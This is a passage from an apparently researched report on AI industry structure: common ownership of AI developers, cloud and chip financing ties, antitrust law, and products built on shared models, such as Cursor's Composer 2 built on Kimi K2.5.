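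Suppose two developers each have half the market, and one investor owns 10 per cent of both. The other 90 per cent of each developer belongs to a separate owner with no stake in the rival, and influence is proportional to shares. The top of the fraction is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the bottom is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Each developer's managers therefore value a dollar of the rival's profits at about 1.2 cents. The product of the two market shares, 50 × 50 = 2,500, counts once for each developer, so shared ownership adds 5,000 × 0.01 / 0.82, or about 61 points.

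The answer depends heavily on what we assume about the other owners. In each row below, the common investor still owns 10 per cent of each developer, and no other owner has a stake in both.

| Owners of the other 90 per cent of each developer | Common investor's influence | Value of the rival's dollar to managers | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10% | 1.2 cents | 61 |
| Nine people with 10% each | 10% | 10 cents | 500 |
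| 900 people with 0.1% each | 10% | 92 cents | About 4,590 |
| 900 people with 0.1% each | 1% | 50 cents | About 2,510 |
| A vast number of tiny holders | 10% | Almost $1 | Almost 5,000 |
| Any of the above | None | Nothing | 0 |

With a vast number of tiny holders, the MHHI is almost 10,000, the score of a monopoly, although 90 per cent of each developer belongs to people who would gain from real competition. The formula gives these people almost no weight because each gains so little from any decision, even though they all have the same interests. A manager who answers to 900 small shareholders would probably not run the company for the benefit of the one large shareholder who also has a stake in the rival. The very high figures are therefore hard to take at face value.

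### Applying the formula to non-voting shares

Amazon owns part of both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its Anthropic shares carry almost no votes. If votes are the only source of influence, Amazon has almost no influence over Anthropic's decisions, including how it treats OpenAI.

An investor can have influence without votes, for example because the company also depends on it for computing. Nobody knows how to turn that kind of influence into a number for the formula. In the table, a common investor with 1 per cent of the influence adds about 2,500 points when the other owners are small, while one with none adds nothing. The MHHI therefore cannot settle whether non-voting shares protect competition, because the result depends on the value of g, which has to come from evidence about how the company makes decisions.

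A large private owner with most of the votes would lower the figure, as in the table's first row. Anthropic's founders are hard to fit into the formula because their votes far exceed their share of the profits. As they give stock away and that share shrinks, the formula gives less weight to their wish for Anthropic to earn more than its rivals. It also does not account for any goals founders have besides making money.

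Removing an investor's votes also has a limited effect when the investor is a competitor. Google sells its Gemini models to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and it decides for itself how hard to compete. If a customer worth $100 in profit leaves Gemini for Claude, Google loses the $100 but gains $13.40 through its Anthropic stake. This can affect Google's choices even if it has no influence over Anthropic. In a market with only Google and Anthropic at half each, the formula would add 2,500 × 0.134, or 335 points, all of it from Google's side. Google would still lose a net $86.60 on each such customer, so it has a strong reason to compete.

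Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus, which Lichtenberg quotes, that three of its investors, Microsoft, Google and Amazon, also compete with it, buy from it and help to distribute its models. It warns that the resulting conflicts of interest are difficult to foresee fully or reduce.

### What happened to airline fares

The best-known attempt to test the theory is Azar, Schmalz and Tecu's *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), which studied fares on US airline routes from 2001 to 2014. The same few asset managers were among the largest shareholders of several competing airlines. The researchers calculated the MHHI for each route in each quarter and checked whether fares rose on routes where shared ownership had increased.

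"Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership", a study of US airlines, found that fares on the average route were 3 to 7 per cent higher than under separate ownership. Shared ownership also raised measured concentration by about ten times the amount that US guidelines then presumed likely to increase market power. To guard against coincidence, the researchers separately examined ownership changes caused by BlackRock's 2009 purchase of Barclays Global Investors, a rival asset manager. The deal changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to any particular route, and the link with fares remained.

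The main objection is that the MHHI combines ownership terms with each airline's share of passengers on the route, and those shares can change along with fares for reasons unrelated to ownership. An airline that becomes more popular, for example, may gain passengers and raise prices at the same time. In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022) separated the parts of the measure and concluded that the correlation with fares came from the market shares, not from ownership or control.

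Kennedy, O'Brien, Song and Waehrer had reached a similar conclusion in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2017). They replaced the MHHI, which O'Brien had helped to develop, with terms derived more directly from a model of how airlines set prices, and found no evidence that common ownership raised fares. Lewellen and Lowry (2021), in *Does Common Ownership Really Increase Firm Coordination?*, raised a problem with using mergers of asset managers as natural experiments. The BlackRock deal took place just after the 2008 financial crisis, so some effects that earlier studies had attributed to shared ownership may reflect differences in how firms came through the crisis.

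Azar and his colleagues have defended their result, and later work suggests how it could arise without anyone telling an airline to raise fares. In *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023) found that executives' pay depended less on their own firm's performance where its shareholders also held shares in its competitors. Such executives have less to gain from a costly fight for customers. But this finding supports only one step in the argument, and the re-analyses leave the estimate of 3 to 7 per cent too uncertain to apply to another industry.

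The airline finding would be especially hard to apply to AI. The airline researchers could compare thousands of routes with different mixes of competitors, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they sell to much of the world at once. Their market shares depend on whether they are measured by users, revenue or computing, and prices for a given level of performance fall quickly for technical reasons. Those changes could easily hide an effect of a few per cent.

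For a buyer such as the grid operator, shared investors might lead two suppliers to bid slightly higher. But the list of 95 names is a poor reason to reject two companies that would otherwise be good backups for each other, because a fund that owns 2 per cent of each plays no part in training the models or running the servers.

### Could shared investors slow a race?

Common ownership might have some good effects. If developers cut corners on safety to beat one another, an investor in all of them has a reason to object, since it profits whichever developer wins but loses if an accident ruins the whole industry. In *Externalities and the Common Owner*, Condon (2020) argued similarly that investors who own a slice of the whole economy may gain by making oil companies cut their emissions, because limiting climate change can benefit their other holdings by more than they lose on oil shares.

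Suppose that two AI developers have an equal chance of winning a market, and that the winner will be worth $1 trillion and the loser nothing. One developer can rush, which would raise its chance of winning to 60 per cent but carry a 5 per cent risk of an accident that leaves both companies worthless. An investor with 10 per cent of that developer alone would want it to rush, because the expected value of the stake would rise from $50 billion to $57 billion (0.95 × 0.6 × $100 billion). An investor with 10 per cent of both would want it to be careful, because rushing would lower the expected value of the two stakes from $100 billion to $95 billion.

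*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), contains a more general model with a similar result. Each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed, and the risk of disaster grows with "enmity", which is how much worse it is for a team if a rival wins than if it wins itself. Shared ownership ought to reduce enmity. But the risk in the model also grows when teams know more about one another's progress, so a shared investor who passed on such information could make a race worse.

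The argument works best when an investor holds equal stakes in the developers, but actual stakes are unequal. On the figures above, an investor with a stake in only one developer would accept an accident risk of up to 16.7 per cent. Microsoft, with about 23 per cent of OpenAI and 0.09 per cent of Anthropic, would accept almost the same risk from a rush by OpenAI. Amazon, with 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and perhaps 6 per cent of OpenAI, would accept a risk of up to 7.7 per cent from a rush by Anthropic, or nearly 11 per cent counting its unconverted notes. Amazon would oppose any rush by OpenAI, even a safe one. Such an investor has more reason to help its preferred developer win the race than to slow the race down.

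These thresholds also cover only the investor's own losses. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while an accident serious enough to destroy two companies would probably harm many people who own no shares in either. An index fund that holds most of the stock market would bear more of that damage than a venture capital firm. Venture capital managers typically keep about a fifth of the profits and take on little of any loss, which gives them a reason to favour large gambles.

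Restraint would also have to extend to other competitors. Siegler notes that Meta has no stake in either OpenAI or Anthropic, and Chinese developers have largely different backers. If shared investors persuaded OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, a developer outside their portfolios might take the lead. The investors can foresee that they would then lose money without making anyone safer.

The shared investors' behaviour so far gives the argument little support. They have helped OpenAI and Anthropic raise a combined total of more than $310 billion, which pays for faster development. Karan Mehandru, an investor at Madrona Venture Group, told the Times that few large funds want to say "We missed both". Siegler sees the technology companies' stakes as hedges that pay off whichever developer succeeds, but such hedges work just as well if the race is fast. The record is incomplete, since conversations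 about safety may have taken place in private.

Finally, an investor can restrain a developer only if the developer listens to it. The contracts that keep Amazon and Google from voting at Anthropic make it harder for them to soften its competition with their own products, and also harder to insist on caution. Giving them more votes would make both easier, and a share certificate cannot limit its owner to using the vote for safety.

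## Influence through loans, cloud contracts and board seats

Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, but they finance it, sell it computing power and resell its models, all of which Anthropic would find hard to replace. A developer in that position has a reason to consider its partner's wishes even if the partner never makes a threat, so the partner can have material influence without a vote. The terms are usually in private contracts, so someone could identify all of a developer's shareholders and still not know which bank could call in its loan.

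### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, can demand such contracts under section 6(b) of the FTC Act. That section lets it order companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked for their agreements, evidence of their influence over one another and their internal analyses of the deals.

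The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The partnerships gave the cloud companies a financial interest in the developers and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services. To varying degrees, the contracts also included exclusive arrangements, consultation rights and access to technology and confidential figures.

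The staff had to protect trade secrets, so they anonymised or blacked out much of what they found. They often write that "at least one" partnership contained a certain term, so the reader cannot tell whose contract it was. Their evidence came only from the five companies and mostly ended in September 2024. They did not assess whether anyone had broken the law or harmed competition.

The commission voted 5–0 to release the report, according to the FTC, but two commissioners objected to part of it. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, welcomed the description of the contracts because Congress and the public deserved to understand them. He dissented from the chapter on what the partnerships might lead to. He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and that readers should skip that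 chapter or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He also wanted the commission to ensure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025) thought the study left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play significant roles in shaping AI markets. She suggested that future work examine whether contracts between such companies could restrict speech in the products people use.

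The two commissioners' objection is a good reason to distrust the staff's predictions, for example that a cloud company might deny computing power to its partner's rivals, but it does not affect the staff's account of what the contracts contained. Anthropic's stock market filing has since added names and amounts to some of that account.

### Money that arrives in stages

Google and Amazon have each held back some of their money for Anthropic, which leaves them with more bargaining power than if they had handed it all over on the first day. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the conditions for releasing the rest. The spending figures in the table come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), and the Broadcom figures come from a Reuters article carried by KSL, *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease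 its chips*.

| Company | Money offered under the 2026 agreements | Condition for the later money | What Anthropic has committed to pay the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | About $10 billion for shares, then up to $20 billion | Revenue targets, and conditions in certain computing contracts | At least $121.3 billion |
| Amazon | About $5 billion for shares, then up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity | At least $110.0 billion |
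| Broadcom, a chip company | Up to $42 billion in notes | Anthropic can use the notes only for chip rent | $125.2 billion over five years |

Anthropic can request Google's later money until December 2030, but Google can defer the funding tied to revenue if Anthropic's sales over the previous 12 months fall short. Google's purchase of shares alongside the listing also reduces the available amount by up to $10 billion. Rijo puts the sum that Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion rather than $20 billion, and the difference may be the $10 billion that Google invested at the start. Amazon pays its later money in instalments of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches capacity milestones under their commercial agreements.

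These conditions can influence Anthropic without anyone at Google or Amazon giving instructions. Suppose Anthropic wants to delay a new model by six months for more safety tests. The lost sales could leave it short of a revenue target, and Google could then defer the money. Amazon's condition could have a similar effect if Anthropic wanted to slow its purchases of computing power or move them to another cloud.

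This influence is probably weak at present. Anthropic told investors that it had historically exceeded Google's targets. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had also raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it before the listing. A company with that much cash can wait for a $5 billion instalment. The conditions would matter more after a year of poor sales, when other investors might also hesitate. Outsiders cannot judge how close that is, because Anthropic redacted Google's revenue targets and the capacity figures in Amazon's milestones.

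Zinner points out that Amazon and Google can each waive the cap on their own stake in Anthropic, so the caps give Anthropic little protection if it wants to keep those stakes small.

### Bills that don't depend on use

Long-term spending commitments make it expensive for a developer to leave a supplier. Anthropic must pay the minimum amounts to Google and Amazon, and another $44.9 billion to Microsoft, even if it uses less computing power than expected. The three contracts end between 2033 and 2036. Anthropic can end them early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, though it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft contract if Microsoft never delivers the capacity. Sean explains that Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver.

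Anthropic can't easily respond to worse service from Google by moving its work to another cloud, because it would have to pay both companies. Its contracts with SpaceXAI, the SpaceX subsidiary that rents it Nvidia chips, are much easier to leave. They are worth up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either side can cancel on 90 days' notice. This also lets SpaceX, which owns the maker of Grok, withdraw computing power from a competitor at short notice.

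How much a supplier can ask for also depends on how badly it needs the customer. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of each of Anthropic's commitments with the supplier's total revenue. The commitments were equal to about 1.5 per cent of revenue at Amazon, 2.1 per cent at Microsoft and 4.1 per cent at Alphabet, but 39 per cent at Broadcom and 63 per cent at SpaceX. Losing Anthropic as a customer would have little effect on Google's accounts but a large one on SpaceX's, so Anthropic probably has more bargaining power with SpaceX, even though SpaceX can also cancel.

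OpenAI's commitments are larger, but much less is public about them. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion in signed computing contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic, including amounts that are only upper limits. OpenAI's total includes about $300 billion for the software company Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft. Most of its contracts have no published cancellation terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money it must spend.

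The FTC's staff found internal documents suggesting that more than one cloud company saw its investment in an AI developer and its sales of computing power to that developer as linked, although at least one company had publicly described these as separate decisions by separate teams. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another noted that it risked little by building servers for its partner, since it could use them itself or rent them to others if the partner ran out of money.

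### Selling through the supplier

Cloud companies also run online marketplaces where their customers can buy other developers' models. The cloud company bills the customer, deducts a fee and passes the rest to the developer. Sales through these marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes. The share was 11 per cent in 2023 and 47 per cent in 2025.

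A marketplace owner can influence a developer by changing its fees or by promoting its own models over the developer's. It may also know the customers better than the developer does. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft could each lose business by treating Claude badly, because customers could buy it from one of the others. The FTC's documents show that cloud companies wanted the most capable models on their platforms, partly to attract business to their other services. The 44 per cent figure covers all the marketplaces together, so no one company controls that much of Anthropic's sales.

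Amazon has an unusual extra protection for the $6.2 billion of older Anthropic convertible notes it held before the listing. When one of these notes falls due, Amazon can recover the loan by withholding money it owes Anthropic under commercial agreements. An ordinary lender would have to wait for the borrower to pay, or go to court.

### Exclusive rights, advice and advance notice

A supplier has the most influence over a developer that may not use any other supplier. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and both companies reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft supplied it with computing power, unless Microsoft agreed to an exception.

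Exclusivity terms can also restrict what the developer sells. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model to its own customers before it was available on its partner's cloud, or offer them a much better version than the one there. Such a term limits competition between the two partners even if neither owns a stake in the other.

Technical differences between clouds can keep a developer with its supplier after an exclusive contract ends. Amazon and Google offer their own AI chips only through their clouds, so a developer that has built its software around those chips has to rewrite parts of it to leave. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. Changes to its public code suggest the move was still under way 17 months later.

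A consultation right requires a developer to hear its partner's views. At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives a chance to advise the developer, and at least one entitled the cloud company to advance notice of important decisions. Both rights let the partner object before a decision is final, though neither includes a veto. A developer would probably take an objection more seriously from the company that runs its servers than from a small shareholder. The FTC's staff found that partners used these rights to differing extents, so a contract clause is weak evidence of actual influence.

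Board seats give an investor a more direct part in decisions. A director votes on matters such as budgets, strategy and the choice of chief executive, while an observer can usually attend meetings and speak but not vote. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the partnership. A company spokesperson said at the time that Microsoft would still receive information from OpenAI, which planned regular meetings with its main partners.

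### What investors and suppliers can learn

A large investor in a private company usually has a right to regular accounts, and often to the budget. Investors can use these to check how the company is using their money, but a competing investor that sells its own models may also learn which of the developer's products are growing fastest. Venture capital contracts often allow a company to withhold trade secrets or exclude competitors, though a large backer can negotiate better access.

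The cloud companies in the FTC's study could learn much more about their AI partners than financial accounts would show. At least one saw weekly revenue trends and the number of customers who bought directly from its partner. Some partnerships gave the cloud company access to models, training methods or other core technology. In at least one, engineers from one company could spend most of their time working at the other, and a company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs.

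One company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model became competitive. In such cases, the cloud company needs the developer less as it learns more, which shifts the balance between them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have the rights and the people to continue the work itself. A developer cannot rely on threatening to leave such a partner.

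A cloud company that runs a marketplace also learns about developers in which it has no stake. It can see which models its customers use, and at least one company used these figures in business decisions. A supplier can therefore learn a good deal about two rival developers even if no investment contract gives it a right to information. The FTC's staff reported what companies could see and what some intended to do with the information, but did not show that any company had used it to harm its partner.

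### How Broadcom's loan pays Broadcom's rent

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Broadcom's agreement with Anthropic, signed in March 2026, is an especially clear case because the money never leaves Broadcom.

Google designs AI chips called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Broadcom turns the designs into chips that can be manufactured. Broadcom also leases TPU equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for five years, at a total cost of $125.2 billion. Equal quarterly payments would be about $6.3 billion each.

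Suppose Anthropic owes Broadcom $6.3 billion in chip rent for one quarter. It pays $5.3 billion in cash and covers the other $1 billion with a note, which is a promise to pay later. The agreement forbids paying out any of the loan in cash, so Broadcom accepts the note as payment instead of lending Anthropic cash for the rent.

The note carries interest of 9 per cent a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues it while in breach of the agreement. The interest is added to the debt every quarter instead of being paid, so it compounds. Over five years, a $1 billion note would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares, which would make Broadcom, or another financier that it brings in, a part-owner of its customer. Several of the conversion prices in Anthropic's financing agreements are blacked out, so the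 public can't calculate how large such a stake might be.

Broadcom gains a customer in Anthropic, which might otherwise have rented fewer chips, and some power over Anthropic if it gets into trouble. Certain defaults could make much of the remaining rent due at once and limit Anthropic's ability to pay it with notes. Anthropic has also put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Broadcom has much less say while Anthropic pays on time, but in a crisis it could agree not to enforce its rights in exchange for Anthropic raising its prices, cutting its research or buying more chips.

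Anthropic also has some leverage over Broadcom, which expects Anthropic to become its largest computing customer in 2027. If Broadcom forced Anthropic into bankruptcy, it could lose both the future rent and the money it had lent. Broadcom therefore has a strong reason to be patient, and perhaps to lend more than it intended.

Broadcom's influence matters more because it also works for OpenAI. Tom's Hardware reported that Broadcom is developing custom chips for OpenAI, the same role it has with Google's TPUs. Its decisions about prices and production can therefore affect two rival developers. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's roles as supplier and financier create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to computing power.

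Critics of circular financing worry that suppliers are funding their own sales and making demand look stronger than it is. Robert Leitao of the investment bank Rothschild & Co told Reuters that the industry's financing was a concentrated bet on two companies earning enough revenue. But suppliers in many industries, including car makers, lend to their customers, and the sale is genuine if the customer can repay. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. The notes can cover only about a third of the rent, so most of the money for Broadcom's chips will have to come from outside the circular financing.

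### Why merger law rarely applies

The UK's long examination of Microsoft and OpenAI shows that a company can have great influence over another and still fall outside merger law. British law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence. The next is de facto control, where a company can in practice determine another's policy without owning a majority. The highest is legal control, which normally comes with a majority of the votes. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if a company gains a level of control it did not have before.

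The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019, so the question was whether that influence had since become de facto control. Vaithyanathan describes the evidence on both sides. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, supplied all of OpenAI's computing power, held an exclusive licence to its technology and had informal access to its leaders. But by the time the CMA decided, OpenAI had found other investors and arranged a line of credit with banks. Microsoft had also exchanged its exclusive supply arrangement for a right of first refusal, the right to offer new capacity before OpenAI bought it elsewhere.

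The CMA asked for comments in December 2023 and announced its decision on 5 March 2025, according to its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*. It found that Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not become de facto control, so merger law did not apply. Changes the companies made during those 15 months contributed to the decision. The CMA stressed that it had not found the partnership free of competition concerns, according to National Technology's *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

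This rule favours a company that gains influence early. Microsoft reached the lowest level of influence when OpenAI was small and little known outside the industry. OpenAI later became far more important, but that did not create a new deal for the CMA to review. The size of Microsoft's influence mattered less than whether it had crossed from one legal category to the next, and the CMA acknowledged that there is no "bright line" between the categories.

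In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a new company, OpenAI Group PBC, in which Microsoft disclosed a stake of about 27 per cent. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud work, and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Vaithyanathan sees this as replacing one form of dependence with another. That is partly right, because OpenAI still has to buy a great deal from Microsoft. But OpenAI is less dependent than it was when only Microsoft could supply it. It can now choose other suppliers without offering Microsoft the work first, and its contract with Oracle is about as large as its contracts with Microsoft.

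Under British law, a supply contract can give one company material influence over another, even without a large stake. According to the law firm Weil, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority considered this possibility when it examined Microsoft's partnership with the French developer Mistral, and accepted that Microsoft did not have material influence. Germany's competition authority decided that Microsoft's work with OpenAI was not subject to merger control.

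Brazil's competition authority ordered a review of Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an AI developer whose chief executive left to run Microsoft's AI division in March 2024. The deal's revenue figures were too low for a compulsory review, but article 88(7) of Brazil's competition law allows the authority to review smaller deals, and it decided that this one was much like a conventional acquisition. The case does not show that Brazil would review a loan or a cloud contract, because Inflection lost its leader to Microsoft, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI still run their own businesses. Brazil cleared Microsoft's partnership with Mistral in 2026.

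### Two boards, one investor

US law treats board seats separately from mergers. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bans many interlocking directorates by forbidding one person to serve as a director or officer of two large competing corporations. The ban applies even if the person passed on no secrets and prices did not rise. The director usually resolves a violation by leaving one of the boards.

The ban on competitors sharing directors has wide exemptions for companies that compete only a little. For example, it does not apply if the competing sales make up less than 2 per cent of either company's total sales. A company with $200 billion in yearly sales, roughly what Microsoft had in 2022, could therefore sell almost $4 billion of competing products and still share a director with an AI developer. The investor Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years,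 until he left OpenAI's in March 2023. During most of that time both companies' sales of AI models were small, though their plans already overlapped.

The ban's wording also fits venture capital poorly, because a firm may send different people to different boards. Sequoia Capital, an early investor in two US delivery companies, put one partner, Michael Moritz, on Instacart's board and another, Alfred Lin, on DoorDash's. DoorDash delivered restaurant meals at first, but in 2020 it also began delivering groceries, as Instacart did. The US antitrust agencies argue that the ban covers such cases because the firm acts as the director through two people. Few courts have ruled on this argument.

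The ban names directors and officers, so it is doubtful whether it covers board observers. It does not stop an investor from owning shares in two rivals, receiving both companies' accounts or advising both chief executives. Most of the roughly 95 investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic could comply by staying off the boards. An investor with a contractual right to information might learn nearly as much as a director, without owing the company a director's duty of loyalty.

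### The case against broader rules

Some critics see little for regulators to fix. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argues that the FTC's study contains no disturbing findings. Ferguson suggested that AI may be the most significant challenge yet to large technology companies' dominance. On this view, the partnerships are part of a fiercely competitive market in which developers need enormous sums and technology companies are willing to provide them.

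There is good evidence of competition. Microsoft could not keep OpenAI to itself, and Anthropic buys computing power from at least four companies that also make AI models. Google helps fund Claude even though Claude takes customers from Gemini. If these investments were meant to stop developers from challenging their backers, they have not worked so far.

Competing developers still depend on the same suppliers. More than half of the $1.57 trillion in AIStockWire's list goes to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic may compete hard for a contract to run part of a power grid while relying on the same company for servers. The buyer would get a good price, but would still need to know whether one supplier could interrupt both services.

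A broader merger test would also have drawbacks. Vaithyanathan acknowledges that a rule broad enough to catch dispersed influence could also catch ordinary investment. Banks routinely attach conditions to loans, venture investors ask for accounts, and factories sign long contracts with minimum payments. If every such term could trigger a merger review, a small developer might wait months for money it needed immediately. Delays would hurt small companies most. In 2023 one cloud company in the FTC's study admitted that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed AI chips for short periods. Making it harder for startups to find financing could leave buyers with fewer independent suppliers.

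A narrower rule could apply only where a company funds a developer, competes with it and supplies something the developer cannot easily replace. This would cover Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not pension funds or most banks. It would also miss Broadcom, which does not sell its own AI models, even though a default could give Broadcom more power over Anthropic than any of those three companies has.

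## Products from different companies that run on the same model

Companies that share no investor, lender or director can still sell the same model under different names. In the grid example, C did this by training B's open model further. Other companies resell access to a model, route requests among several models, merge models, or train one model on another's outputs.

### Routes to a shared model

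Reselling takes the least work. The reseller's software sends each customer's question to another company's model over the internet and shows the answer under its own brand. Cursor, a tool for writing software, sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI long before it had one of its own, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* points out that Cursor was competing with both companies while depending on their models, which left it little freedom over prices.

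A router is software that chooses a model for each request, for example by price or by how hard the question looks. Two products with routers may share a model for only some questions. Suppose one product sends 70 per cent of its requests to a model and another sends 60 per cent of its requests to the same model. If the routers choose independently, both products will use that model on 42 per cent of questions. If both routers favour it for hard questions, the overlap could reach 60 per cent and include most of the cases where a second opinion is worth having.

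Routing services can also offer the same model from many hosts. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that in July 2026 the AI model marketplace OpenRouter was already selling Kimi K3, a new Chinese open-weight model, from seven providers. A buyer who had contracts with three of them would be using the same model on different servers.

To train an open base further, as C did, a company downloads the weights and changes them as it likes.

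Merging combines the weights of several models into one. A developer can average them number by number, or start from the shared base and add up the changes that each model made to it:

w_merged = w_base + (w_1 − w_base) + (w_2 − w_base)

If a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in a model trained on switching logs and 0.47 in one trained on incident reports, the merged weight is 0.51. Merging generally works only for models with the same base, because the weight in a given position has to serve a similar function in each. It therefore tends to add a model to an existing family and seldom combines models from two families.

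In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The developer needs only the teacher's answers, which some developers have collected through false accounts, and the student can have a completely different design. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* refers to testimony by Elon Musk that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service, and links to a Forbes article about xAI distilling OpenAI's models. If xAI did distil them, some of Grok's behaviour comes from the models of a competitor that Grok's owner has sued.

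| Route | What passes downstream | Who can change it later | What a buyer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reselling | Answers | The model's supplier | The reseller's brand, and sometimes the model's name |
| Routing | Answers from whichever model the router picks | Each model's supplier, and whoever runs the router | One brand, often without the name of the model that answered |
| Further training | All of the base's weights | The company that trains it further | A new model name |
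| Merging | A blend of several models' weights | The company that merges them | A new model name, perhaps with one of the parents |
| Distillation | Imitated behaviour, but no weights | The student's developer | A model that looks unrelated |

Distillation is the hardest of these to trace. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that different models can produce the same output, so an answer does not identify a single source. They add that users often see little of the supply chain above them, although large customers can put pressure on suppliers. A utility could insist that its contract name the base model, but most customers have to rely on the supplier's announcement.

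### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

On 19 March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, its own model for writing software. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" and gave its prices and test scores, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor also credited the improvement to its first run of "continued pretraining". The word "continued" implied an earlier model, but Cursor did not say which one or who had made it.

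Within hours, a developer who posts on X as Fynn found that the Cursor app was requesting a model called "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". According to VentureBeat, Fynn discovered this by passing the traffic between the app and Cursor's servers through a program that could read it. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. The letters "rl" stand for reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.

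The discovery depended on two oversights by Cursor. It had left the base model's name in the label, and it had not blocked this kind of interception, although it had done so for the previous version, Composer 1.5. Cursor soon restored the block. If the label had not named the base model, an outsider would have needed a provenance test, which compares the models themselves.

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, confirmed the link the same day. He said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 20 March, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided "the foundation". It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, which hosts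 models, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Robinson's figure measures how much work each company did, and is weak evidence of how closely the two models resemble each other. The weights that Composer 2 took from Kimi started at the values Moonshot had given them, and the share of computing power does not show how far they then moved. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Composer* puts the company's own share of the computing power at 85 per cent, which leaves 15 per cent for the base, even though both versions start from the same copy of Kimi K2.5.

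Cursor may also have breached Kimi's licence by staying silent. The licence allows commercial use, but a commenter on *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* quoted a clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on its interface. The clause also covers products that use only a derivative of the model. Moonshot AI's licence for a sister model has the same clause, but with the name "Kimi K2".

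Cursor was almost certainly above the threshold at launch. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that it took in $608 million between 14 August and 30 September 2026, or nearly $400 million a month. Even if its revenue had grown tenfold since March, it would have exceeded the threshold. VentureBeat concluded that Cursor may not have complied with the requirement. But the two companies' hosting partner had a commercial agreement, which could have replaced the public terms, and Moonshot did not complain in its statement.

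Cursor has been much more open since. Later in March its researchers published the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 and explains why they chose it. Cursor's launch notice for Composer 2.5 also named the base model. But Cursor still has not disclosed the data it used for further training, or which model wrote the practice tasks for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If that model came from another developer, Composer 2.5 may have a second, undisclosed ancestor.

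### What a derived model inherits

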